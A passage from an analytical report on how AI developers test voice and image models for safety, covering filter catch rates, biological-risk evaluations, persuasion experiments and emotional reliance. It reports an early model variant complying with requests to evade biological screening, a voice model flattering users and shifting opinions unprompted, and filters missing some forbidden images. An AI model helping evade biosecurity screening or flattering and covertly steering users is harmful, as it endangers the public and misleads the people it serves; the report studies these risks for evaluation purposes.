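| Gore | not tested | not tested | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The older voice mode's scores of 0.74 and 0.63 for illicit behaviour do not contradict the near-perfect scores of 2024, because OpenAI chose the prompts to be hard for the older models. It built each category of real prompts around cases where those models had not given ideal responses, and aimed the synthetic prompts at areas where it expected them to do badly. The scores therefore do not measure how often the older voice mode gave unsafe answers in ordinary use. OpenAI also tested the latest version of the older voice mode, which may have differed from the one it released in 2024.

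The same choice exaggerates the improvement. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of prompts, but on different ones. If a tester collects the prompts on which the first model failed and gives them to both, the second will pass all of them and look far safer, although the two are equally safe overall. The real bias is probably smaller, since the older voice mode still passed most of the prompts. GPT-Live-1 may well be safer, but the gap between 0.74 and 0.97 doesn't show how much safer.

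The scores do show that the 2024 tests missed some unsafe answers. In 2024, OpenAI reported a perfect score in audio for both violent and non-violent crime. Two years later, the voice mode gave an unsafe answer about a quarter of the time in a set of real conversations that OpenAI had assembled. Real users' requests are more ambiguous than test prompts, and OpenAI noted that real users also have longer conversations and are more persistent. A developer that had stopped at the converted text tests would not have found these cases.

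The new tests don't show whether voice caused the failures, because some of the prompts might also have got past a text model's safeguards. To measure how well safeguards transfer from text to voice, OpenAI would have had to give the same prompts in writing to a comparable model, and it published no such comparison.

OpenAI wrote that it transcribed the real recordings, then generated the model's response and evaluated it. This suggests that GPT-Live received a transcript instead of the person's voice. For the synthetic prompts, it received audio from a speech generator. If the real recordings were used only as transcripts, neither set of scores shows how the model responds to the sound of a real person who is drunk, frightened or very young.

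On real prompts, GPT-Live-1 scored lowest for emotional reliance, the risk OpenAI had noticed but not measured in 2024. Its score was 0.82, down from 0.88 for the older voice mode. OpenAI called this a slight regression and said it was not statistically significant. If a drop of 0.06 was not significant, the category probably had no more than a few hundred prompts, which is too few to rule out a real decline. On synthetic prompts, the score rose from 0.72 to 0.91.

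OpenAI also ran three rounds of red teaming on GPT-Live, starting before the model had any safety training. Testers worked without the released product's filters and monitors, and their topics included scams, distorted audio and voices that sound like a child's. OpenAI published no scores from this work, but it reported that even the early model followed the rules on voice cloning and impersonation, while sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm needed most of the attention. By 2026, OpenAI was mostly dealing with harms that text chatbots also have, whereas the striking problem in 2024 had been a model that copied its users' voices.

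Some of GPT-Live's safeguards are nevertheless specific to voice. The system can interrupt or end a call, or play a spoken safety message. On 31 July 2026, about three weeks after the launch, OpenAI began adding a digital watermark to GPT-Live's audio so that people can check whether a recording came from OpenAI's models.

### Comparing the same request across modalities

*Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), built by researchers outside the companies, provides the comparison that the GPT-Live tests lack. It converts each of 972 prompts into 24 forms using text, images, audio and video, alone and in combination. Because the underlying request stays the same, any difference in safety must come from its form or from how well the model understood it. A model that mishears a dangerous request and gives a harmless answer looks safe, although it might have answered a clearer recording differently. The benchmark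 therefore takes comprehension into account. OpenAI reported no such check for its 2024 comparison of text and audio.

For plain requests, the difference between text and speech seems to be small. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) compared the toxicity of two models' answers to the same prompts in writing and in speech. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave somewhat more toxic answers to spoken prompts, while Alibaba's Qwen2 gave somewhat more toxic answers to written ones. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) found that refusal rates for openly harmful requests stayed high in audio, and that Google's Gemini models refused more often in audio than in text. Both studies are consistent with OpenAI's finding that refusals carry over from text to speech.

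Models do much worse when the danger is in the sound. For example, the right answer to a question about alcohol may depend on whether the speaker sounds like an adult or a child, which the words alone do not show. In *VoxSafeBench*, a reference model responded safely almost every time when the researchers wrote this kind of information into the transcript, but models that had to pick it up from the audio did far worse on every type of cue. Since a model can apply the safety rule when the information is written, the difficulty seems to be in applying it to something heard.

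Sometimes a model detects the cue but does not act on it. In one of the *VoxSafeBench* tests, GPT-4o's audio model detected background speech in 57.5% of cases but took it into account in only 8.3%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro detected it in 91.5% and acted on it in 94.3%. Not all voice models have this failure, then, but a developer would not discover it by converting its text tests to neutral synthetic speech. The failure is consistent with the finding in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* that speech models hold acoustic information but mostly do not use it.

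Filters have a similar weakness. *Omni-UBench* (October 2026) tested 15 general models and specialised safety filters on more than 183,000 examples in text, images, audio, video and mixtures. The specialised filters reacted too strongly to patterns in the text and struggled to recognise harmful requests whose meaning was spread across modalities, a problem OpenAI had already described in 2023 for pictures with words. General models showed strong potential as filters even without special training, which is encouraging for developers who use one model to check another, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o's pictures.

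Following this view also takes a lot of testing, because modalities can be combined. A model that accepts text, images and audio can receive them in seven combinations, including each one alone. Adding video raises the number to fifteen, more than doubling what there is to test. Developers will have to choose which combinations to test, and the choice matters for products already in use. For example, OpenAI lets people type and attach pictures during a call with GPT-Live, while the scores it published for the model in July cover spoken prompts.

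## The view that dangerous-capability tests must be repeated in the new modality

The third view is that a developer adding a modality should repeat its dangerous-capability tests as well as its content tests, even if the model has passed in text. One reason is that any test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, so a model that gives poor answers to written questions about laboratory work could still produce more harmful drawings.

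Drawings also convey some things better than prose does, such as how to tie a knot. Practical laboratory work depends partly on knowledge of this kind.

Another reason to repeat the tests is that a filter that reads text can check what the user asked for but not what the model drew. OpenAI tested the filters for ChatGPT Images 2.0, the image generator it released in April 2026. It wrote 3,112 prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures, let the model draw them, and used an automated grader to decide which pictures broke the rules. It then worked out which of those pictures each layer of filters would have caught. The generator has a standard mode and a thinking mode, in which the model reasons and can search the web before it draws. OpenAI repeated the prompts in thinking mode because the first run produced too few forbidden pictures to measure.

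| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Forbidden pictures caught by the check on the prompt | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Forbidden pictures caught by the check on the picture | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Forbidden pictures caught by either check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Forbidden pictures missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

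In thinking mode, the check on the prompt caught fewer than half of the forbidden pictures. The check on the finished picture caught another 184, or 40% of the total.

The low figure does not necessarily mean the prompt filter works worse in thinking mode. OpenAI trained that mode to turn forbidden requests into harmless pictures, and this probably works most reliably when the request is blatant. The remaining forbidden pictures would then come mostly from innocent-looking prompts, which a text filter also tends to miss. Forbidden pictures that got past both checks made up about the same share of all pictures generated in the two modes (0.87% and 0.84%).

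OpenAI gave no separate figures for biology, so the filters may work better or worse there. The results are a good reason to check pictures as well as prompts, but a developer still needs a dangerous-capability test to know whether its model can draw anything a weapons filter would have to catch.

### What outside researchers and evaluators argue

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), one of the broader outside studies, covers seven models across text, vision and image generation, and concludes that safety is "shaped by modality, language, and evaluation scheme". Image generators did relatively well on the types of image that regulators restrict, but became unreliable when prompts were ambiguous or deliberately deceptive. This supports testing each modality separately, but the evidence is about how well models follow safety rules, so it supports new content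 tests more directly than new dangerous-capability tests.

In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, calls testing new models before release "a necessary step" towards preventing biological misuse. In its tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%.

A later assessment shows that a test result from an earlier model can be wrong for a newer one. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant of that model rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening when OpenAI's outer filters were off. Earlier models had refused under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with all safeguards on had refused throughout.

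SecureBio's other results give more support to the view that old assessments carry over. It found mixed changes in the model's biological abilities and no distinct jump, so a developer that had assumed these abilities would stay about the same would have been roughly right. However, the model's refusals did change. Neither SecureBio report is about adding a modality, but if refusals can disappear between two versions of a text model, a developer has little reason to assume they will hold after a switch to pictures.

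### How OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 for biological risk

OpenAI put the third view into practice for biology when it released Images 2.0 on 21 April 2026. Axios (2026) reported that all users would get the standard version, paying subscribers would also get thinking mode, and outside developers would have access.

OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances, including biotoxins (poisons that living things produce). It asked a bioweapons expert to assess the pictures, and the expert found a few of them accurate enough to "potentially provide novice uplift on harmful tasks".

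An accurate picture does not necessarily give uplift, and OpenAI did not report comparing the pictures with textbooks, web searches or ChatGPT's written answers. The expert's finding suggests that *D*, the extra help that pictures give on top of text, could be above zero, but it does not show how large *D* is.

OpenAI also did not publish the number of prompts or pictures, or say whether the pictures came from thinking mode. That mode can produce up to eight pictures at once and keep the objects in them consistent, according to heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web*. Such a series could explain a procedure better than a single infographic, so a test of single pictures might underestimate the product's risk.

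OpenAI set the model's safeguards "as if" it had reached High, without concluding that it had. OpenAI had made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser and run code. It treated that product as High in biology and chemistry although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice.

The decision led OpenAI to add new safeguards to Images 2.0. The company wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images and had a reasoning model check all inputs and outputs against it. If the model detects a violation, generation stops. OpenAI also uses the model's findings, along with other signals and human review, to look for continuing misuse, and it can suspend accounts as a result.

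OpenAI tested the monitor on 772 images that it described as falling into the biological risk category. It found that the monitor's recall (the share of dangerous images it catches) and precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) were comparable to those of its text filters, but it gave neither figure. The description of the test is also puzzling, because if all 772 images were dangerous, every alarm would be correct and there would be no point in measuring precision. Presumably the set included harmless images on biological subjects, or OpenAI measured precision on other images.

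### Why OpenAI set aside cyberattack and self-improvement

OpenAI did not report any tests of Images 2.0 for cyberattack or self-improvement, because image models cannot write and run code.

The argument is convincing for self-improvement, because an AI system that speeds up AI research has to run experiments, and it cannot run a picture of a program. Biology is different because someone making a toxin does the work by hand, so a picture that shows them what to do may be enough.

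The argument is a little weaker for cyberattack because a person could learn a technique from a diagram, although code in a picture adds little to code in text. The argument also depends on which tools the generator has. Thinking mode already uses some, but OpenAI named only web search in the card. OpenAI would have to revisit its reasoning if it let the generator run code, but it did not commit to doing so in this card, as it had in the GPT-Live card.

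### The change since March 2025

Thirteen months earlier, OpenAI had decided that GPT-4o's image generator needed no new Preparedness tests, despite its own warning about weapons schematics. The result for Images 2.0 does not mean that GPT-4o would have failed the same test, because GPT-4o's pictures might have contained too many mistakes to be useful. OpenAI credited Images 2.0 with much better knowledge of the world and the ability to produce dense text, both of which an accurate infographic needs. According to heise online, its knowledge extended to December 2025, which OpenAI intended to improve educational and explanatory pictures in particular.

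The April result makes it harder to defend a general rule that pictures never need their own test. The 2025 decision was reasonable mainly because GPT-4o was far below High in text. By April 2026, OpenAI had been treating some of its text products as High in biology for nine months, so pictures could no longer push those products over the threshold. OpenAI instead needed to know whether the image generator could give people dangerous information that OpenAI's text safeguards would have blocked.

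OpenAI released Images 1.5 between the GPT-4o generator and Images 2.0. *Nowość* (2025), the Polish version of OpenAI's announcement of 16 December 2025, describes it as editing pictures precisely and generating them up to four times faster. The Images 2.0 card links to a system card for the GPT-4o generator but only to the product announcement for Images 1.5, which suggests that OpenAI published no separate card for that version. If so, the public has no record of when between March 2025 and April 2026 OpenAI began to think that generated pictures needed a biological test.

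### ChatGPT Images 2.5: answering test questions inside an image

OpenAI used a different method for the next version, which it released on 8 September 2026 as two models, Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) explains how the company adapted tests it already had for language models:

1. OpenAI gave the image model a question from an existing biology or cybersecurity test.
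2. It told the model to generate an image containing both its visible reasoning and a final answer.
3. It graded only the final answer, using the test's original criteria.

OpenAI concluded that neither model reached High in biology or cybersecurity. It still kept the precautions from April and continued to treat the models as High in biology when setting their safeguards. It again left out tests for self-improvement because the models cannot run code. In April it had given the same reason for leaving out cyberattack tests, and it did not explain why it now included them.

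The space for reasoning is meant to elicit the model's best performance. Language models often do better on hard questions when they write out intermediate steps, because they can use each step in producing the next. Whether this helps an image model depends on how it generates pictures. OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4o's image generator as autoregressive, meaning that it produces a picture piece by piece, each depending on the earlier ones. Such a model could use reasoning it had already drawn. A diffusion model, the type OpenAI used for DALL·E, refines the whole picture at once, so it would produce the reasoning and the answer together. OpenAI did not state which type Images 2.5 is, or whether the visible reasoning improved its scores.

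The method lets OpenAI compare image models with text models. If both answer the same questions and OpenAI marks their answers in the same way, the difference between their scores shows how much knowledge and reasoning is lost when the answer has to be drawn. OpenAI could also easily repeat the test for each new version. But it did not name the tests or publish any scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether the models were just below High or far below it.

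OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model aimed at life-science research, lists biology tests of the kind OpenAI could have adapted. They include open-ended questions about laboratory protocols and a multi-select test on virology troubleshooting, in which the model picks the correct options from a list. An image model could answer the second test by drawing a few letters, and it would get the same mark whether or not the rest of the picture was a clear diagram.

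The main weakness of the method is that it treats the picture only as a place for the model to write its answer, and so measures what the model knows. The reason for testing in the new modality was that a picture might convey something that words do not, but if the model drew a useful diagram as part of its reasoning, the diagram earned no marks. A model could also know the right answer and fail because it drew a word illegibly, which would make it look less capable than it is.

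The cybersecurity result probably means less than the biology result. In its hacking tests, GPT-4o used security tools over many rounds, which a model that only produces pictures cannot do. OpenAI must have used questions whose answers fit in an image, and answering those well would fall far short of carrying out an attack.

OpenAI's two methods therefore measure different things. In April, an expert looked at whole pictures and judged whether they would help a novice, while in September, OpenAI graded answers and compared the results with a threshold. The September result does not show that the expert was wrong, because the expert never said that Images 2.0 had reached High.

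OpenAI did not report repeating the expert assessment for Images 2.5, although it listed more accurate infographics among the improvements. The pictures that worried the expert in April were of this type, so the new model might have produced more of them. Keeping the safeguards was sensible for that reason, and also because OpenAI rated the image models alone, while people can use them alongside text models that it treats as High, such as those in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

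A test of the missing part would have to give one group of people written instructions and another group the same instructions with pictures, then compare how well the two groups did a harmless task that required similar skills. That would measure *D* directly. Neither of OpenAI's image cards describes a test like this.

### Images 2.6 and moving pictures

OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026, eight weeks after Images 2.5. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) describes it as faster, with more precise editing and one new form of output, short animated GIFs.

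An animation can show movement, which text and still pictures don't convey well. A short loop is unlikely to help with a weapon for most purposes, but the reason for testing pictures separately from text also applies to animation. Having the model draw its answer inside an image would be a poor test of whether movement helps, because a written answer is the same whether or not the picture moves.

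OpenAI published a system card for this version too, and summarises it as covering the model's capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance (ways of showing where a picture came from). The summary does not mention biology or the Preparedness Framework, but it is only one line long.

### Cost, delay and needless precautions

Repeating dangerous-capability tests takes money and expert time, but the tests that OpenAI ran for images seem to have been fairly cheap. The first needed a set of prompts and an expert to look at the results, and the second reused questions and marking schemes that OpenAI already had. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported that people were creating more than 3 billion pictures a week. A company running a product of that size can afford both tests. A study with people doing laboratory work would cost far more, and requiring one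 for every update would be unreasonable.

Testing can also delay a release. When SecureBio assessed GPT-6.2 Astra, it got access on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished its report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after the testing began. That is short compared with the months OpenAI spent preparing GPT-4o's voice mode, but it is a large part of the eight weeks between Images 2.5 and 2.6. A developer could reduce the delay by running the full tests only when a version adds a form of output or becomes much better at producing accurate diagrams.

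The most serious objection is that few new modalities offer a plausible path to severe harm. This is a good reason not to repeat every test, but it is weaker for biology, where an expert has already found pictures that might help someone cause harm. Even so, an infographic about a toxin is far from enough to carry out an attack that kills thousands of people, and only studies of people doing practical work could show how much it helps.

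Precautions based on uncertain evidence also affect people with no bad intentions. Teachers and students are likely to use an image generator that is good at educational pictures, and some will want diagrams of toxins or viruses. OpenAI has not published how often its biological monitor blocks such harmless pictures. If it often does, tests showing that these pictures add little risk could justify loosening the safeguards, so a developer that wants fewer restrictions also has a reason to test.

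## Whether voice, images and video make a model more persuasive

Some of OpenAI's outside testers got GPT-4o to repeat false information and conspiracy theories aloud. They worried that people would find these more convincing spoken than written, especially if the user told the model to speak with emotion. In response, OpenAI cited its experiments on how far the model could change people's views.

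### OpenAI's persuasion tests of GPT-4o

In text, GPT-4o's articles and chatbots were not more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. This put the model just above the threshold OpenAI had set in advance between Low and Medium risk.

OpenAI changed its method to test voice, surveying more than 3,800 people in US states where three election forecasters all considered the Senate race safe, presumably to avoid influencing a close election. Participants either listened to an audio clip or had a conversation, and the speaker was either GPT-4o or a human. The model's clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of the human conversations.

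| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| What the model produced | Articles and chatbots | Audio clips and spoken conversations |
| What OpenAI compared it with | Articles by professional writers | Human audio clips and conversations with a person |
| What OpenAI measured | Opinions on political topics | Hypothetical party preference |
| Result | Not more persuasive overall, but ahead in 3 of 12 comparisons | 78% of the human effect (clips), 65% (conversations) |
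| Effect after one week | Not reported | −0.72% (clips), 0.8% (conversations) |
| Rating | Medium | Low |

After a week, the effect of the model's voice had almost disappeared. OpenAI gave no margins of error for the two follow-up figures, so the negative figure for clips may be due to chance. It also did not report how much of the human speakers' effect remained, so it is unclear whether the model's influence faded faster than a person's. After the follow-up survey, OpenAI played participants clips arguing for the other side.

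The two ratings are not directly comparable, partly because OpenAI used different comparisons. In text, it compared chatbots with articles, while its voice study compared the model's conversations with human conversations. Articles cannot answer questions or objections, which probably helped the chatbots. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a set of experiments on adults in the UK, found that conversation was more persuasive than a single written message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. OpenAI did not say whether chatbots or articles won the three comparisons in text.

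The studies also measured different outcomes. Someone's preferred party is probably harder to change than their opinion on a single topic. Results for one outcome may not predict results for another. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between AI's effects on what people thought and its effects on what they did.

Even the two voice results are hard to compare, because each is a percentage of a different human effect. Suppose a human clip shifts opinion by 4 points and a human conversation shifts it by 6. The model's clips would then shift it by about 3.1 points and its conversations by 3.9, so the conversations would be more persuasive despite their lower percentage.

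OpenAI's results are evidence that GPT-4o's voice was less persuasive than human speakers in 2024. To find out whether adding voice makes a model more persuasive, a developer would have to assign people at random to type or talk to the same model about the same topic, and measure the same outcome for everyone.

### Experiments with speech and avatars

Evidence comparing the persuasiveness of voice and text agents "remains sparse", according to *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026).

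One of the closest studies is *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), an experiment with 576 people in the United States. Participants spoke with one of four avatars, typed to a text chatbot or had no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, the climate activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson and an unnamed woman. All the conversations were about sustainability, and the researchers gave the avatars and the chatbot the same facts. Before and after, participants picked one product from each of four pairs, in which one product had less packaging than the other.

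The researchers compared each avatar directly with the text chatbot:

| Avatar | Extra low-packaging choices, out of 4 | Difference in environmental attitudes, on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed woman | 0.40 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Beluga whale | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Greta Thunberg | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Emma Watson | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The unnamed woman is the fairest comparison with the chatbot because both had the same neutral persona, while the other avatars had their own persuasive strategies. Adding a face and a voice to that persona led people to choose about 0.4 more low-packaging products but did not clearly change their attitudes.

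This is evidence that the form of a conversation can matter when the facts stay the same. However, the choices were hypothetical, and none of the avatars made people more willing to donate or to share information about climate change. The text chatbot had no measurable effect on choices compared with having no conversation, so the avatars were compared with a weak baseline. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the voice from that of the face or of speaking instead of typing.

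About two months later, 287 participants returned. Only those who had talked to the whale still chose significantly more low-packaging products than people who had no conversation. Some participants had repeated their conversation in the meantime, so this result does not show how long the effect of a single conversation lasts.

Another experiment, *Future You* (2025), found no advantage for voice or avatars, although it measured feelings instead of persuasion. People talked with an AI version of their future selves, and their hopefulness rose by 0.33 points with text and by 0.37 points with either voice or an avatar.

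Other studies show that AI can persuade people through speech, but they don't show that speech is more persuasive than text. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found persuasive effects with both speech and text. Its audio group had only 24 people, who could also read a transcript during the conversation, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the voice itself.

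Frantzi and colleagues studied speech with a much larger sample. They asked 616 people in the UK to rate, from 0 to 10, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then talked with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. The researchers gave the model a side to defend in some conversations, but did not tell it to persuade anyone.

Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model defended that view, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it defended the opposite. When the model had no assigned side, they still moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough". A voice assistant can therefore influence opinions without anyone intending it to, but the study had no text group for comparison. It also used a pipeline, so a native voice model might have had a different effect.

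Frantzi and colleagues also found that participants rated the model as more persuasive when it flattered them or avoided challenging them, but this behaviour was not associated with a greater change in their opinions. The testers who worried about emotional speech may have been right, but an impression that a voice sounds convincing is weak evidence that it changes people's opinions.

The choice of voice can also affect how persuasive a model is. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people spoke by phone with AI agents that had the same instructions but a randomly assigned male or female voice. Neither voice was more persuasive overall, but female voices were less persuasive when they argued for positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes. A developer that tests only one preset voice could miss such differences.

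### Why speech might reduce AI's advantage over people

AI has become much more persuasive in text than OpenAI's 2024 results suggest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI was more persuasive than every group of humans tested, including professional canvassers and elite debaters. It shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did on a 100-point scale, even though they had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

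Much of the advantage seems to come from how quickly AI writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over debaters they had coached fell from 4.1 points to zero, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

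Voice would impose a similar limit. At a normal speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say, and the listener can't skim it. Human opponents can make their case faster by speaking, because the debaters typed only about 34 words a minute. In the feminism study, both sides together said about 1,310 words in ten minutes, while the AI alone wrote about 1,900 in a typical conversation in the text study.

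Moving from text to speech should therefore reduce AI's advantage over people. This would fit OpenAI's finding that GPT-4o's voice was less persuasive than human speakers, although OpenAI tested an older model and measured something different.

Speech could also persuade in ways that do not depend on the number of claims, for example by building rapport. Hackenburg and colleagues leave this possibility open, but cite recent studies that suggest any gain may be small. One found that political messages were slightly more persuasive as video than as text. Another found that adding attentive, non-judgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive.

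An assistant that talked while showing its evidence on a screen could combine rapport with a large number of claims. Voice might also reach people who would never type to a chatbot for 14 minutes, the median conversation length in the text study. An experiment that measures the effect of each conversation would miss this added influence, because it would come from people having more conversations.

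### Fabricated images are a different problem

People may take a fabricated photograph as a record of a real event, whereas they can judge the reasons a chatbot gives in an argument, even if they judge them badly. To measure the risk from fabricated photographs, researchers would have to test whether people believe the event happened and act on that belief. The conversation experiments instead measured changes in opinions, choices or feelings.

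*Whale You Go Green?* comes closest to testing how people react to a fake photograph or video that they believe is real, because it used generated likenesses of real people. But the researchers told participants in advance that the figures were AI simulations with no connection to Thunberg or Watson, so the study doesn't measure that reaction. All four avatars had similar effects on product choice, so fame seems to have added little in this study.

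Text alone can also mislead people. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants were hardly more likely to feel that the other side had made things up when a larger share of its claims were false (correlation 0.05). True and false claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. A fabricated picture might make a false claim even more believable. Researchers could measure this by showing two groups the same false claim and adding a fabricated picture for only one of them.

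Developers also need different safeguards for the two problems. They can make a model refuse to generate a picture of a politician being arrested, or mark pictures so that people can check where they came from. These marks do little to reduce persuasion in ChatGPT, because its users already know they are talking to an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

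Cloned voices used for fraud raise the same problem as fabricated photographs, because the victim is wrong about who is speaking. OpenAI's persuasion trial did not test impersonation, so its Low rating for voice does not cover that risk.

### Emotional reliance on a voice

A person can become attached to a model even when it isn't trying to persuade them. In 2024, OpenAI warned that GPT-4o's human-sounding voice might make people trust it too much, including when it stated something false. OpenAI also thought that lonely people might benefit from talking to the model but come to need other people less. And because the model politely lets users interrupt whenever they like, people might start to interrupt each other in the same way.

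OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tested some of these concerns in a randomised trial (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). They assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice.

The results were initially the opposite of what OpenAI had feared. People in both voice groups were less lonely than those using text, less emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less likely to use it in problematic ways. The differences were small, and the largest was in emotional dependence, with coefficients of −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one.

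These advantages shrank or reversed among people who used the chatbot for longer each day. With heavier use, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising with other people and more problematic use than text. The engaging voice did not show the same clear reversal, so making a voice less expressive may not make it safer.

The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the overall differences. The researchers assigned voices at random, but participants largely decided how long to talk. Some may have talked more because they were already withdrawing from other people. The analysis accounted for how lonely or dependent participants were at the start, but it could not rule out other reasons someone might talk to a chatbot for hours.

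The trial is still much better evidence on voice than OpenAI's later content tests. The emotional-reliance test that OpenAI gave GPT-Live does not follow people over time, so a model could do well on it and still have many dependent users. OpenAI has published no comparable trial of GPT-Live, which behaves more like a person on the telephone than the 2025 voice mode did.

Users' attachment to a model could also make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues note that text messages can be unusually effective when they come from someone the recipient already knows, whereas the people and AI systems in their experiments were strangers to the participants. If people come to treat a voice assistant as a friend, single-conversation experiments may underestimate its influence. Frantzi and colleagues also suggest that the cumulative effect of daily use could be substantial.

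An experiment with text gives some reason to doubt this. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested an assistant that tried to bring arguments about universal basic income into people's ordinary conversations. A single open conversation with an AI shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, 0.31 more than the covert assistant did. Long exposure alone therefore did not make covert persuasion powerful, but the experiment did not test whether people who are attached to a voice are easier to influence.

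### How persuasion left OpenAI's framework and partly returned

GPT-4o's overall risk rating was Medium only because of persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025. It also left persuasion out of its new "research categories", which are risks it continues to study although they do not meet its criteria for regular testing. OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons too, but included them in the research categories.

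OpenAI's main reason was that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, and said it was contributing to these, for example by working on an industry standard for tracing the origin of content and supporting state laws on the subject. Its rules already banned using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and it said it would keep looking for influence operations, which are coordinated and often covert attempts to shape public opinion.

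The work on tracing content could help against fabricated pictures and recordings, but it would do little about an assistant changing its users' opinions in conversation, the effect OpenAI had measured for GPT-4o.

Critics objected that OpenAI was overlooking serious harm. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) quoted Courtney Radsch, an AI ethics researcher, who argued that persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects manipulated media, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive.

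An AI safety researcher who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through the terms of service. He said the risk was vaguer than that of a chemical attack and hard to measure before release. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized much of the new framework but agreed with dropping persuasion. Its author was less worried about models changing people's views than about their ability to manipulate and deceive.

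OpenAI was probably right that the effects it had measured fell short of its definition of severe harm. GPT-4o's voice was less persuasive than a person, and its effect was close to zero after a week. Later research on text is less reassuring. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after the conversations and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A shift of 1.9 points could still matter in a close vote if a campaign reached enough people. Such harm would be very difficult to express in deaths or dollars, so OpenAI's definition is a poor tool for deciding whether persuasion matters.

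OpenAI had already run a persuasion trial with thousands of people, and academic researchers have since run larger ones, so the argument that persuasion is hard to measure is less convincing. Predicting from such a trial how a model will affect an election is much harder than measuring persuasion.

OpenAI partly restored the risk in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists "harmful manipulation" alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. The framework defines this as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate the public.

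OpenAI treats manipulation differently from the other three. It describes levels of capability for those three but not for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It also argues that monitoring models after release may address these risks better than testing them beforehand. The document therefore does not commit OpenAI to repeating the GPT-4o trial when it adds or changes a voice.

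Monitoring makes sense for influence operations, because the damage depends heavily on how many people a campaign reaches. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is. A company can look for networks of accounts that spread the same message, whether it is text, audio or video.

But monitoring cannot show whether a new voice changes more minds than text. People who choose to talk differ from people who choose to type, and OpenAI does not normally know what either group believed beforehand. Unintended influence is also hard to detect by monitoring. In the feminism study, for example, nobody had told the model to persuade, so there was no campaign to find. A randomised trial could compare voice with text and detect unintended influence, and OpenAI could run one during a gradual release like that of GPT-4o's voice.

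Google DeepMind moved in the other direction in September 2025, when it added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. But Google cleared Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, an image generator, based on a language model's results. Those results are a weak basis for judging manipulation risk, because a language model cannot produce a photograph of something that never happened.

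## Whether images and live guidance add to biological uplift

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 but kept biological weapons, the category in which images and speech could most plausibly lead to severe harm. Laboratory workers learn much of their craft by watching and practising. Some of what they learn, such as what healthy cells look like, is hard to put into words, and researchers call it tacit knowledge. A model that can look at a beginner's results, or talk them through a step while their hands are busy, might therefore help where written instructions would not.

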